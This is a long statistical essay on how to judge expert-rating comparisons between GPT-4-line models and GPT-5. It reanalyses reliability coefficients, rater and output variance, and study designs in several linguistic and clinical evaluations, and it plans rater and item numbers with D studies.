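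If the figures are averages over fourteen linguists, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of one linguist. An average of 0.86 corresponds to 0.86 / (14 − 13 × 0.86) = 0.30 for one linguist, and an average of 0.96 corresponds to 0.63. For the six clinicians, the same averages would correspond to 0.51 and 0.80. So a single linguist's scores would be a fairly poor guide to what colleagues think, even though the panel's average is dependable.

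One linguist's ratings, with a reliability of 0.30, would still be more reliable than one expert's in *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, a study of answers about high-risk human papillomavirus infection. Reliability in that study was between 0.13 and 0.22 for one expert and between 0.42 and 0.59 for the average of five. Georgiou's panel figures are higher partly because that panel had nearly three times as many raters.

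The ICC adds little to the case for GPT-5, though, because it rises when some criteria get higher scores than others, which has no bearing on the gap between the models. Georgiou also reports values between 0.63 and 0.90 for Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely scores on different criteria rise and fall together. Raters who were generous on one criterion therefore tended to be generous on the others. They may have been lenient towards both models, which would cancel out in the comparison, or they may have liked one model's text, which would affect the gap.

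### How lucky could one lesson plan be?

So far the claim has been about these particular texts. Most readers will want to know whether GPT-5 writes better lesson plans in general, but the study has only one plan from each model.

One text from each model isn't enough to distinguish a general GPT-5 advantage in lesson planning from a particular strength on second language acquisition or a lucky draw. The error formula divides both the model-by-item variance and the output variance by one. Georgiou's standard errors include neither variance, and no reanalysis can add them. An analyst can only calculate how large they would have to be to overturn the result.

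If the raters were perfect, the gap's error variance would be twice the combined model-by-item and output variance for one model. The mean lesson-plan gap of 0.714 would not be statistically significant if its standard error exceeded 0.714 / 1.96 = 0.364. Dividing by √2 gives the corresponding limit on one model's standard deviation, 0.26 points. If the quality of a model's lesson plan typically varies by more than about a quarter of a point for reasons specific to the topic and the attempt, the gap is no longer significant for lesson plans in general.

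The corresponding limits are 0.51 for clinical diagnosis, 0.37 for research, 0.24 for ethics and 0.06 for assessment. Rater error lowers these limits. With the largest possible rater error, the limit falls to 0.18 for lesson plans and 0.40 for clinical diagnosis.

A quarter of a point isn't much on a scale from 1 to 5, and a single output can matter. The largest gap in the research domain was on accuracy, at 1.57 points, and Georgiou notes that GPT-4's text contained a factual error about the Greek alphabet. GPT-4 might not have made that mistake on a second try. But dropping the accuracy criterion lowers the mean research gap only from 1.04 to 0.93, so this error alone doesn't explain the result.

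### Evidence from repeated outputs

Other researchers have given models the same prompt many times, which gives some idea of how much outputs vary. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, 2026) asked twelve models for creative uses of a plastic bottle. They worded the request in ten ways and collected 100 responses from each model to each wording. A computer program scored the originality of every idea from 1 to 5.

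Differences between repeated responses accounted for 10.6% of the variance in originality, and the interaction between model and wording for 12.1%. The repeated responses had standard deviations from 0.03 to 0.19 points, or about 0.09 overall. The variance shares imply a standard deviation of about 0.10 points for the interaction and about 0.14 for the two combined, which is below the limit of 0.26 for lesson plans.

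But these conditions would make the variation look small. Each response's score was an average over about 10 to 250 ideas, so differences between individual ideas largely averaged out. All ten prompts also asked for the same thing, whereas two lesson plans might be on different subjects. Even so, the gap between two successive OpenAI models depended on the wording. GPT-5.1 was 0.47 points ahead of GPT-5.2 when the prompt told the model it was the most creative person on the planet, and 0.08 points behind when the prompt banned titles and colons. Haase and colleagues warn that studies with a single sample risk mistaking this kind of noise for a real effect.

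Human experts have found larger swings. In the papillomavirus study, five experts scored three rounds of answers from ChatGPT-5.5 Instant and DeepSeek-V3. ChatGPT's mean total score barely changed, at 21.39, 21.79 and 21.57. DeepSeek's fell from 21.61 to 19.39, then rose to 21.11. DeepSeek therefore led by 0.22 points in the first round but trailed by 2.40 in the second, so a researcher who used only one round could have put either model ahead. Three rounds are too few to estimate a variance, and the study treats the comparison as descriptive.

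When a model answers the same short factual question repeatedly, how much its grades vary depends a lot on the question. Experts in *Performance of ChatGPT-4 as an Auxiliary Tool* graded 30 answers to each of 30 questions about orthodontic radiology. ChatGPT-4 got the same grade all 30 times on half the questions, and its grades varied on the rest. Scores were more consistent in *Performance of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and DeepSeek-V3 in Patient-Facing Information*, where ChatGPT-4o's accuracy score stayed the same on a second try for 90% of items.

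None of these studies measured how much a 75-minute lesson plan varies from one attempt to the next. A model can vary more in a long text, for example by choosing a debate in one version and a lecture in another. But a rater scoring the whole plan may forgive a weak activity if the rest is good. A combined standard deviation of 0.26 points seems plausible for lesson plans. A value of 0.51 would be fairly large for clinical diagnosis, so that result is safer, despite its smaller panel.

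### Treating the five domains as five tasks

The study has five items, one in each domain. An analyst who makes no separate claims about lesson plans or ethics can treat the domains as five sampled tasks and ask whether GPT-5 is better on average. The task is then the unit of analysis, and the spread between the five mean gaps includes model-by-item variance, output variance and some of the rater error.

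The gaps on the five tasks are 0.71, 0.17, 1.42, 1.04 and 0.67, with a mean of 0.80 and a sample standard deviation of 0.46. The standard error of the mean is 0.46 / √5 = 0.21. With only five tasks, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, from 0.23 to 1.38.

On tasks like these, experts like these would therefore probably score GPT-5 higher than GPT-4 on average, but the lead could be anywhere from slight to very large. A cruder test that ignores the size of the gaps gives weaker evidence of a lead. All five gaps are positive, but if the models were equally good, five gaps would all have the same sign about 6% of the time.

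The calculation is rough because each domain has its own criteria, and it averages points for creativity with points for safety awareness as if they were the same. It also includes the clinical gap, which is the largest and comes from a different panel. Without that gap, the mean falls to 0.65 and the interval runs from 0.08 to 1.21.

The same fourteen linguists rated four of the domains. If some of them like GPT-5's style whatever the subject, their preference shifts all four gaps in the same direction without adding to the spread between domains. In the worst case, where all the linguists' leftover disagreement comes from this preference, the standard error rises from 0.21 to about 0.30. The mean gap would still be 2.7 standard errors from zero, but with so few tasks that is close to the threshold for statistical significance.

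Georgiou also chose the tasks rather than drawing them at random. Four concern language teaching, language learning or attitudes to languages, and the clinical one concerns a language disorder. The study tests "ethical reasoning" with one question about why people find some languages beautiful, so readers would learn almost nothing from it about how GPT-5 handles a dilemma in end-of-life care. Georgiou acknowledges that the panel was small and specialised, and that performance in real use may differ.

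The spread between domains gives another yardstick for the one-text problem. A standard deviation of 0.46 for the gap corresponds to 0.46 / √2 = 0.33 for one model. If texts on different topics within a domain varied this much, the lesson-plan and ethics results would not generalise, with limits of 0.26 and 0.24, but the research (0.37) and clinical diagnosis (0.51) results would. The 0.33 figure is probably too high, because two lesson plans have more in common than a lesson plan and a diagnosis. The plastic-bottle study's figure of 0.14 is probably too low, and the lesson-plan limit lies between the two.

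*GPT-5: a teacher's tool or its replacement?* (Filatov, 2026) provides a little evidence from similar tasks. Filatov compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 on a lesson plan about English accents, the marking of student essays and a research plan. GPT-5 was again preferred, on new topics and with new outputs. Its plans were more detailed and its feedback on essays was deeper. Depth of feedback was also the only assessment criterion on which Georgiou found a significant difference. But Filatov apparently judged one text from each model for each task, without a panel or numerical scores, and knew which model had written each text. The comparison is a reason to expect that Georgiou's result would hold for a different lesson plan, but it can't show how large the gap would be.

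## Checking clinical comparisons that use many cases

Georgiou had twenty raters but only one text from each model per domain. Clinical researchers tend to ask three to five specialists to mark answers to dozens of cases. With that many cases, one lucky answer matters much less, but the extra cases don't reduce the error from raters' preferences.

The studies below compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, which are later models in the GPT-4 line, and not with the original GPT-4.

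### Sports injuries: a gap of one point from one rater

In *Large language models in sports injury care*, Kaya, Huri and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 fifteen constructed cases, each with a history, examination findings and scan results. The models had to name the likely diagnosis, recommend a treatment and estimate when the athlete could return to sport. Five orthopaedic specialists scored every answer from 0 to 5.

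The median paired difference, which compares GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the same case, was 0.20 points, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.30. This is smaller than the 0.6-point gap between the median case scores, which were 4.00 for GPT-4o and 4.60 for GPT-5 (p = 0.007).

Both figures can be right. At least eight of the fifteen cases scored 4.00 or less with GPT-4o, and at least eight scored 4.60 or more with GPT-5. With only fifteen cases, at least one must be in both groups, so it improved by 0.6 or more. The other cases could have changed very little, and the upper and lower quartiles are the same for both models. The paired difference is the better summary of the gap because the median of fifteen scores can change sharply when one or two scores near the middle change.

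The paper also reports a "large" effect size, a rank-biserial correlation of 0.89. This measures how consistently the cases favour GPT-5, with more weight on bigger differences, but it would be just as high if every difference were a tenth of the size.

Each case score is the mean of five whole-number ratings, so a difference of 0.20 on a case means that one rater's score changed by one point, or that several raters' changes add up to one point. It matters a lot whether the same rater is responsible on every case. In the invented table below, GPT-5 leads by exactly 0.20 on all fifteen cases.

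| Who gives the extra point | Gap on each case | Each rater's mean gap | Standard error from the choice of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same rater on all 15 cases | 0.20 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 |
| Each rater on 3 of the 15 cases | 0.20 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 |

In the top row, four of the five specialists see no difference between the models. If one specialist in five shares the fifth's preference, about a third of new five-person panels (0.8⁵ = 0.33) would include nobody who holds it and would find no gap. In the bottom row, every specialist slightly prefers GPT-5, and a new panel probably would too.

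The p-value is the same for both rows. Kaya and colleagues averaged each case's scores over the raters, and those averages are identical in the two rows. They then compared the averages with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired scores. The test therefore treats the cases as random and the raters as fixed, so its result supports a claim about these five specialists reading other cases.

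The specialists scored each model's answers on separate forms, without seeing the other model's answer to the case. This stopped them from marking one answer down because the other was better. But the paper doesn't give the order of the forms. If everyone finished GPT-4o's form before starting GPT-5's, and became 0.2 points more generous along the way, that alone would produce the whole gap. Shuffling the forms would have prevented this.

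The researchers ran each case three times on each model, but the specialists scored only the first answer. Two other specialists checked the repeats for contradictions and found one, in a treatment that GPT-4o recommended for case 11. The advice was therefore mostly stable, but we don't know whether a second answer would have scored a 4 or a 5.

An analyst could still recover some of the missing information from a chart in the paper, which gives the mean score for every case and model, with an interval based on the five ratings. The analyst could use these to calculate the gap on each case, and often the five individual scores, but could not tell which specialist gave which score. If the paper also reported each specialist's mean for GPT-4o and for GPT-5, ten numbers in all, the analyst could tell which row of the invented table is closer to the truth.

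### Checking an ICC label against its interval

Kaya and colleagues report intraclass correlations of 0.888 for GPT-4o and 0.895 for GPT-5, and label them ICC(2,1), the absolute-agreement form for a single rater. The confidence intervals suggest that the figures are instead for the mean of all five raters.

The check starts from F, the mean square for cases divided by the residual mean square. For the mean of several raters, the consistency ICC is 1 − 1/F, so an ICC of 0.888 means that F is 1 / (1 − 0.888) = 8.93. With fifteen cases and five raters, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from F / 2.11 to F × 2.62, or from 4.23 to 23.4. Converting those limits back gives:

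- lower limit: 1 − 1/4.23 = 0.764
- upper limit: 1 − 1/23.4 = 0.957

The paper's interval is 0.763 to 0.957, which matches apart from rounding. The same steps for GPT-5 give 0.779 to 0.960, exactly as published. If 0.888 were a consistency ICC for one rater, the interval would be about 0.785 to 0.955.

That difference is small, and an interval for absolute agreement also depends on how much the raters differ in severity, so the match alone isn't conclusive. Another part of the paper gives better evidence. Five specialists rated the quality of the case descriptions, and their ICC for the radiological information was 0.512 (p = 0.030). If 0.512 is the ICC for the mean of five raters, F is 2.05 and the p-value is about 0.03, as reported. If it is the ICC for a single rater, F is about 6.2 or more and the p-value is far below 0.001. The single-rater label on 0.512 is therefore almost certainly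 wrong, and the figures for the AI answers carry the same label.

This is an inference from the published numbers, and the raw ratings could prove it wrong. The mistake would be easy to make because SPSS, which the researchers used, prints the single-rater and average ICCs in adjacent rows.

If the figures are averages, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of one specialist:

- GPT-4o: 0.888 / (5 − 4 × 0.888) = 0.61
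- GPT-5: 0.895 / (5 − 4 × 0.895) = 0.63

A hospital that plans to have one specialist approve each answer should therefore expect a reliability of about 0.6 rather than 0.9. In Kishore's tutorial, the same human ratings have a reliability of 0.69 for one rater and 0.87 for the mean of three, so labelling the three-rater figure as single-rater reliability can easily make moderate reliability look good.

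Correcting the label doesn't change the gap between the models or its standard error. The rise in ICC from 0.888 to 0.895 also doesn't support the paper's suggestion that GPT-5's answers are "more stable and clinically reliable". The two intervals overlap almost completely, and an ICC measures how well raters distinguish between answers, not how stable the answers are.

### A test of the model-by-rater interaction

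Published comparisons rarely test whether raters differ in how much they favour the new model, but a February 2026 preprint did. In *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, Hou, Zhan and colleagues had medical experts rate GPT-4o's and GPT-5's explanations of their answers to biomedical questions from 1 (illogical) to 5 (highly coherent). GPT-5 averaged 3.38 and GPT-4o 2.93, a gap of 0.45.

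Four experts rated the explanations, in two pairs. Each pair had its own set of questions, and both members scored both models' explanations for every question in the set, so an expert's severity cancels out of the gap between the models' scores. The experts saw the models only as A and B, and the researchers assigned those letters at random for each question.

Some raters gave higher scores than others in the analysis of variance (ANOVA; p < 0.001), but the difference could also be due to one pair having harder questions. The model-by-rater interaction had a p-value of 0.978. Hou and colleagues conclude that all the evaluators independently preferred GPT-5.

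A small study can easily miss a real interaction, so a non-significant result is not enough to support that conclusion. Suppose each expert scored 99 questions. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.86 for each model, so under the ANOVA's assumptions chance would typically move one expert's gap by √(2 × 0.74 / 99) = 0.12 points. If experts' real preferences also varied by 0.12 points, the test would detect the interaction in only about 27% of studies.

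But a p-value of 0.978 is unusually high. With four raters and two models, it corresponds to an F of about 0.066, so the variance of the four experts' gaps was only 7% of what noise alone would be expected to produce in the ANOVA. Multiplying the noise variance of 0.015 by 0.066 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.03 points for the experts' gaps.

The paper doesn't report this spread, and the calculation assumes that the ANOVA treated the four experts separately. The 99 questions may also be a total, or about 50 per expert, in which case the standard deviation is 0.04. Either way, all four experts preferred GPT-5 by nearly the same amount.

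This is less certain for other experts, because four raters give a poor estimate of a variance. The upper end of the 95% interval is about 3.7 times the estimated standard deviation, so the standard deviation of preferences among experts in general could be as high as 0.16 points. Even then, few experts would prefer GPT-4o overall, and the error from having only four raters would be 0.16 / √4 = 0.08 points, less than a fifth of the gap. For a study with four raters, this is strong evidence that the choice of raters hardly mattered.

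The ANOVA has a different weakness, which is that the paper mentions only model and rater as factors. Two experts who score the same explanation are reacting to the same text, so their scores aren't independent. As a cautious check, suppose there were only 99 questions and the second expert in each pair added no information at all. The standard error of the gap would then be about 0.12, and the gap would still be more than three standard errors from zero. (This assumes that questions which suit one model don't tend to trip up the other.)

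### Questions that a model got wrong

The choice of questions limits the result more than the choice of experts. The experts saw only "mispredicted" questions from nine biomedical sets, where a model's answer differed from the official one. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 averaged 76.8% correct and GPT-4o 65.7%, so a large share of the questions could not have been selected.

The paper doesn't specify which model had to be wrong, and the meaning of the gap depends on this. If the researchers chose questions that GPT-5 missed, the sample contains GPT-5's worst work and a more ordinary selection of GPT-4o's, so the gap on all questions would probably be larger than 0.45. If they chose questions that GPT-4o missed, it would probably be smaller. If both models had to be wrong, the study compares the quality of their reasoning when they fail, which is not what most readers mean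 by a better model.

Some of these answers weren't really wrong. The experts found official answers that were outdated, ambiguous or less specific than the model's. In one case GPT-5 answered "Adult PFAPA syndrome" (a recurrent fever disorder) where the official answer was just "PFAPA syndrome". An expert who reads the explanation would rate such an answer well. A sample of mispredicted questions contains more of these cases than an ordinary sample would.

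With the raw ratings, an analyst could add question as a factor in the ANOVA. If the data also recorded which model was wrong on each question, the analyst could tell whether the gap depends on how the researchers selected the questions.

### Thyroid cancer: scoring the new model months later

In *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines*, Yasser, Barakat and colleagues (2026) asked five models 70 questions about anaplastic thyroid cancer, a rare and very aggressive disease. Three surgical oncologists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria, judging it against three sets of international guidelines.

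| Criterion | ChatGPT 4.1, median | ChatGPT 5, median | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Adequacy | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Clarity | 4.0 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Relevance | 4.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

This is nominally a crossed design, with the same surgeons and questions for every model. But data collection began in March 2025, and ChatGPT 5 came out in August. The surgeons had already scored 280 answers from the other four models when they started on ChatGPT 5. They scored those earlier answers without being told which model wrote them, but they knew when they were reading ChatGPT 5's.

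Every ChatGPT 4.1 score comes from the earlier round and every ChatGPT 5 score from the later one. The model and the rating occasion are therefore confounded, which means that they change together and no analysis of these scores can separate their effects. What the study measures is

measured gap = true gap + change in the surgeons' leniency between rounds

A surgeon's harshness cancels out of the gap if it stays the same in both rounds, but becoming harsher or more lenient between rounds changes the gap. If the three surgeons' standards shifted independently, typically by 0.2 points each, the error in the gap would be about 0.2 / √3 = 0.12 points. If all three shifted in the same direction, for instance because they expected the newest model to be better, adding surgeons or questions would not remove the error.

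The shift could have been in either direction. The surgeons had just read 70 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest median for accuracy, and may have expected more from every later answer. In that case, ChatGPT 5's true lead over ChatGPT 4.1 is larger than the table shows.

Adequacy scores did not rise, which is weak evidence against the surgeons having simply become 0.2 points more generous on every criterion. However, ChatGPT 5's answers may have been slightly less complete, with extra generosity offsetting the difference. Knowing the model's name may also have affected impressions of relevance more than it affected the check for missing treatments.

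Yasser and colleagues called this problem a "temporal confound" and repeated the analysis without ChatGPT 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro still came first and ChatGPT 4.1 last, and the differences in accuracy were still significant (p = 0.004). This is good evidence that the late addition didn't distort the comparison of the other four models. The repeated analysis can't test the gap between ChatGPT 4.1 and ChatGPT 5, because it leaves out ChatGPT 5.

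A better check would have been to mix some of ChatGPT 4.1's old answers with the new ones, remove the models' names and have the surgeons score them all. If the old answers had scored 0.2 points higher than before, the accuracy gap would have disappeared. Mixing the answers would also have made it harder for the surgeons to tell which ones came from ChatGPT 5.

Checking that raters still agree can miss a shift in standards that they all share. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians also rated conversations from one chatbot at a time, though without knowing which chatbot it was. The researchers recalculated the clinicians' agreement after each batch of 30 conversations to catch drift. This would show if the clinicians' standards diverged, but if they all became stricter, their agreement could stay the same while the later chatbots got lower scores.

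The surgeons' agreement is also confounded with the occasion. For accuracy, the ICC for the mean of three surgeons was 0.22 for ChatGPT 4.1 and 0.62 for ChatGPT 5, which correspond to 0.09 and 0.35 for a single surgeon. A wider range of quality among ChatGPT 5's answers would raise the ICC. But AC2, which depends less on that range, also rose, from 0.31 to 0.73, so the surgeons' scores probably got closer together. They may have become more consistent with practice, or ChatGPT 5's answers may have been easier to judge. The surgeons could agree this closely without the extra practice, since AC2 was 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the earlier round.

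The published medians also don't fit the paper's stated unit of analysis, which is one answer's score averaged over three surgeons. Each such average must be a multiple of a third, so the median of 70 of them could be 4.50 or 4.67, but not 4.6. The significance tests don't fit 70 scores per model either. The effect size for accuracy (0.185) and its p-value (0.007) together imply about 60 values, or 12 per model. With 70 per model, an effect of that size would give a p-value below one in a trillion. The tests therefore seem to use averages over groups of questions rather than compare the models on 70 separate questions.

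The corresponding author will provide individual scores on reasonable request. These scores would show each surgeon's gap and the gap on each question, but not how much of either gap came from the change of occasion.

### Melanoma: a gap of 24 points in 604 ratings

A fourth study, *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic and colleagues, 2026), reports how each rater scored each model. It compared four models' treatment plans for 151 real patients with the decisions of a hospital's tumour board, the group of specialists who plan cancer treatment. Four oncologists, who didn't know which model had written which plan, rated from 1 to 4 how strongly they agreed that a plan matched the board's decision.

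ChatGPT-4o averaged 3.258 and ChatGPT-5 Thinking 3.298, a gap of 0.04, or 24 points in total over 604 ratings per model. One oncologist could have produced the whole gap by giving ChatGPT-5 one extra point on 24 of the 151 patients. If all the ratings were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.038, nearly as large as the gap itself. ChatGPT-5 also received slightly more scores of 2 or below (39 against 34).

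The separate quality ratings favour ChatGPT-5 more clearly. It scored significantly higher than ChatGPT-4o on clarity, coverage and agreement with guidelines, but not on clinical applicability (p = 0.611).

The paper includes a chart of each oncologist's scores for each model but no test of the model-by-rater interaction. It attributes some of the disagreement to differences in access to drugs. Oncologists at hospitals with limited access tended to give lower marks for applicability when a plan included treatments such as immunotherapy, because their patients might not be able to get them.

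Differences in access to immunotherapy could easily become a model-by-rater interaction. Suppose GPT-5 recommends immunotherapy for 30 more of the 151 patients than GPT-4o does. An oncologist who can prescribe it gives those plans an extra point, and one who can't takes a point off. If the models' scores were otherwise equal, GPT-5's average lead would be 0.20 points for the first oncologist and −0.20 for the second, and the panel's average would depend on how many members came from each kind of hospital. Neither oncologist is making a mistake, so training the raters better would not remove the disagreement. The researchers would have to decide which hospitals their claim covers.

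Babic and colleagues offer the raw data to other researchers, so an analyst could fit a rater slope and check whether it varies with drug access. The table compares the four designs.

| Study | Crossed | Answers scored per item | Blinding | Test of the gap | Evidence on model-by-rater interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya and colleagues | 5 raters, 15 cases, both models | 1 of 3 generated | Raters didn't see the other model's answer | Wilcoxon test on case means, so raters are fixed | None |
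| Hou and colleagues | Each pair of raters scored both models on its own questions | 1 | Model names hidden | ANOVA with model and rater | p = 0.978, with nearly equal gaps |
| Yasser and colleagues | 3 raters, 70 questions, but ChatGPT 5 in a later round | 1 | Only for the four earlier models | Kruskal-Wallis test, which doesn't pair answers by question | None for ChatGPT 5 |
| Babic and colleagues | 4 raters, 151 patients, all models | 1 | Model names hidden | Friedman tests on the quality ratings | Chart of each rater's scores, no test |

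## Choosing the number of raters, items and outputs

The clinical studies used three to five raters and up to 151 cases. A D study can predict whether adding raters, cases or outputs would most reduce the error in the estimated gap. The researcher chooses the smallest gap that matters, takes variance components from a pilot, predicts the gap's standard error under each possible design and compares the costs.

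### Setting a target for the standard error

Suppose a hospital would switch from GPT-4 to GPT-5 for a lead of 0.7 points on a scale from 1 to 5, but not for much less. The study must then be able to detect a gap of 0.7. This figure should come from the hospital's decision, because a gap measured in a pilot is usually too imprecise to plan with. For example, the gap in the earlier table of four items and three raters was 0.75, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 2.3.

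If the true gap were 1.96 standard errors, about half of all studies would miss it, because the measured gap falls below the true one half the time. To detect the gap in 80% of studies, it has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. The target is therefore 0.7 / 2.8 = 0.25 points. (The true rate is slightly below 80% with a dozen raters, and far below it with three, because a small panel also gives a poor estimate of the standard error.)

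### Predicting the error of each design

The components from the earlier table are 0.50 for items, 0.528 for raters and 0.139 for the residual. They describe differences between the two models' ratings, so the formula needs no factor of 2:

error variance of the gap = 0.50 / items + 0.528 / raters + 0.139 / (items × raters)

With 30 items and 3 raters, the error variance is 0.017 + 0.176 + 0.002 = 0.194 (summed before rounding), so the standard error is 0.44. I calculate the costs below from assumed prices of $50 to write an item, $200 to recruit and train a rater, and $10 for one rater to mark both models' answers to an item.

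| Design | Pairs of answers marked | Standard error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 items, 3 raters | 90 | 0.44 | $3,000 |
| 4 items, 12 raters | 48 | 0.41 | $3,080 |
| 15 items, 10 raters | 150 | 0.30 | $4,250 |
| 30 items, 12 raters | 360 | 0.25 | $7,500 |
| 30 items, 12 raters, 10 items each | 120 | 0.25 | $5,100 |
| 30 items, 20 raters, 6 items each | 120 | 0.21 | $6,700 |

The first two designs cost about the same, and both are far from the target. The standard error can't fall below √(0.528 / 3) = 0.42 with three raters, however many items the researchers add, or below 0.35 with four items, however many raters they hire. A design with fifteen items and ten raters costs about 40% more than either and reduces the error much further, because it reduces both large terms.

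The fifth design reaches the target with the fewest marked pairs. Each of the twelve raters reads only ten of the thirty items, so the panel marks 120 pairs instead of 360, but the standard error rises only from 0.247 to 0.249. Reading more items makes each rater's average gap more precise, but this barely reduces the standard error because most of the error comes from which raters the researchers happened to choose. It would be better to use some of the saved effort to add eight more raters, as in the last row.

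The saving is larger when marking is slow. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's work on a task for the first time, at a cost of $86. If marking a pair cost that much, having each rater read ten items instead of thirty would save about $20,600.

This requires a small residual, the same number of raters for each item, and each rater scoring both models' answers to the same items. Otherwise, rater severity or item difficulty can affect the measured gap.

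The best design would be different with other variance components. In the biomedical study by Hou and colleagues, the four experts' gaps appeared to differ by only about 0.03 points, so adding questions would have helped more than adding experts. In general, if the number of marked pairs is fixed and every rater reads every item, the best ratio of items to raters is the item component divided by the rater component. For the components above, this ratio is close to one to one, though expensive raters would justify more items.

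Researchers can use a D study to estimate how many levels of a facet they need only if they treat that facet as random. *Beyond classical metrics*, an overview of the theory for physiological measurements, gives an example in which tasks are fixed and trials (repeated measurements within a task) are random. In that example, a D study can show how many trials each participant needs, but not how many tasks.

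### How far to trust the pilot

The predictions depend on the estimated variance components, and a pilot with three raters gives only a rough estimate of how much raters vary. The rater component of 0.528 has a 95% interval that runs from about 0.14 to far above 1. With thirty items, reaching a standard error of 0.25 takes four raters if the true value is 0.14 and 22 if it is 1.0.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) shows how unstable agreement can be in a small sample. Three examiners marked essays from the Thai bar exam. Across 15 sets of scores, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.71), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty because the researchers resampled the sets of scores but not the examiners. Replacing one examiner with a language model,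 Claude, raised the alpha to 0.72.

A pilot is more reliable for deciding which facet to increase than for predicting the exact error. Messing tested this by simulating evaluations in which language models do the rating. The D study identified the most effective design change in 98% of simulations, but did little better than chance when two changes were about equally good. When Messing used components from one type of language model to plan for a noisier or less noisy type, the predicted variance was wrong by 55% to 154%, but the recommended change was wrong only 9% to 13% of the time.

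Variance components can also differ between kinds of raters, so the pilot should use raters like those in the main study. In Song and colleagues' essay-marking study, the generalisability coefficient for two tasks and two raters was 0.81 with human raters and 0.71 with AI raters. Someone who planned a human panel from the AI results would have hired more people than necessary.

Researchers who don't trust their pilot can hire raters in stages. They might start with six, re-estimate the variance components, and add raters until the standard error reaches 0.25. They should decide when to stop by the standard error, not by whether the gap is significant. Checking the p-value after every batch and stopping once it falls below 0.05 raises the chance of a false positive.

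### When a second output is worth reading

The item component of 0.50 includes output variance, since the pilot had only one output per item from each model. Suppose output variance accounts for 0.20 of it and lasting differences between items for the other 0.30. With two outputs per item, the item part of the error becomes

(0.30 + 0.20 / 2) / items = 0.40 / items

With 15 items and ten raters, adding a second output per item reduces the standard error from 0.295 to about 0.283. This small improvement costs $1,500 if every rater reads both outputs. Adding 15 new items instead would cost $2,250 and reduce the standard error to 0.264, because each new item also brings new outputs.

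The second output doesn't have to add any marking, though. Five raters can mark the first pair of answers to an item and the other five can mark the second pair. The panel still marks 150 pairs, and the standard error is still about 0.28. The only added expense is running the models again, which usually costs very little compared with an expert's time. The analyst can also use this split to estimate the output variance, as long as they allow for the two half-panels having different raters.

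Repeated outputs matter more when the items are fixed, because no new items can be added. Suppose a company has ten editors who approve everything it publishes, and it will only use the same 15 tasks. The raters and items are then fixed, and nearly all the remaining error comes from the outputs. A second output per item would reduce the standard error from 0.12 to under 0.09.

Researchers should decide how many outputs to use before seeing any, then score all of them or a random selection. Comparing the best of several GPT-5 outputs with GPT-4's only output would widen the gap. In one of Messing's simulations, a developer who submitted ten variants of a model and reported only the best score gained 0.26 points on a 1-to-5 scale.

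### Simulations of more raters against more items

Several research groups have studied how to divide a budget between raters and items. Their results may not apply directly to the mean gap in quality scores, because these groups usually compare models by how closely the models match human labels.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted statistical distributions to human ratings, such as how toxic people find social media comments. They then simulated one model that gave ratings from the same distribution as the humans and another that gave slightly distorted ones. They wanted to find out how many items and ratings it would take to show that the first model was closer to the humans.

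With mean absolute error as the measure, even 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each. For a fixed total number of ratings, more ratings on fewer items worked better, sometimes up to 100 per item. For a measure that counts the items on which each model is closer to the human average, more items helped more than more ratings per item.

The result for mean absolute error doesn't carry over to a mean gap. Suppose the true human average for a comment is 2.0 and a model also gives it 2.0. If five raters happen to average 2.4, the model appears to be wrong by 0.4. Absolute errors can't be negative, so they don't cancel across comments, and it takes many ratings per comment to reduce them. In a mean gap, a rater's positive error on one item can cancel a negative error on another. If every rating came from a different person, as in these simulations, a fixed number of ratings would give the most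 precise mean gap when spread over as many items as possible.

Homan and colleagues assume that ratings are independent from item to item, which they name as a key limitation because the same person usually rates many items in practice. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They simulated studies by resampling ratings from DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. One method drew whole raters and kept each rater's identity across all items. The other drew raters separately for each item, which lost track of who had rated what. In both cases, the worse of the two simulated models had 30% of its responses scrambled.

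With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 when the simulation tracked raters across items and 0.019 when it didn't. Tracking mattered more when the models were closer. With 20% of the responses scrambled, the difference in accuracy was significant at 25,000 ratings without tracking, but with tracking it wasn't significant at any number of ratings up to 50,000.

The untracked method has the same flaw as a mixed model with no rater slope. Pandita and colleagues also looked at a dataset in which separate groups of people each rated a batch of 20 comments. When they allowed for the batches, the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

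These studies still measure agreement with human labels, so their numbers of ratings are not suitable for an expert comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5. The argument for tracking raters still applies, and is if anything more urgent, because an expert comparison may have five raters instead of 123.

### Planning a panel of language models

Language models are much cheaper raters than specialists, so researchers can run large crossed designs with them. In Messing's safety test, the three judges classified every item eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperature settings (which control how random a model's output is). The usual 95% intervals contained the true value 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that included all the measured sources of error.

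Messing's D study for this test gave clear advice:

- doubling the number of items would reduce the variance by 38.7%
- adding five more repeats would reduce it by less than 0.1%
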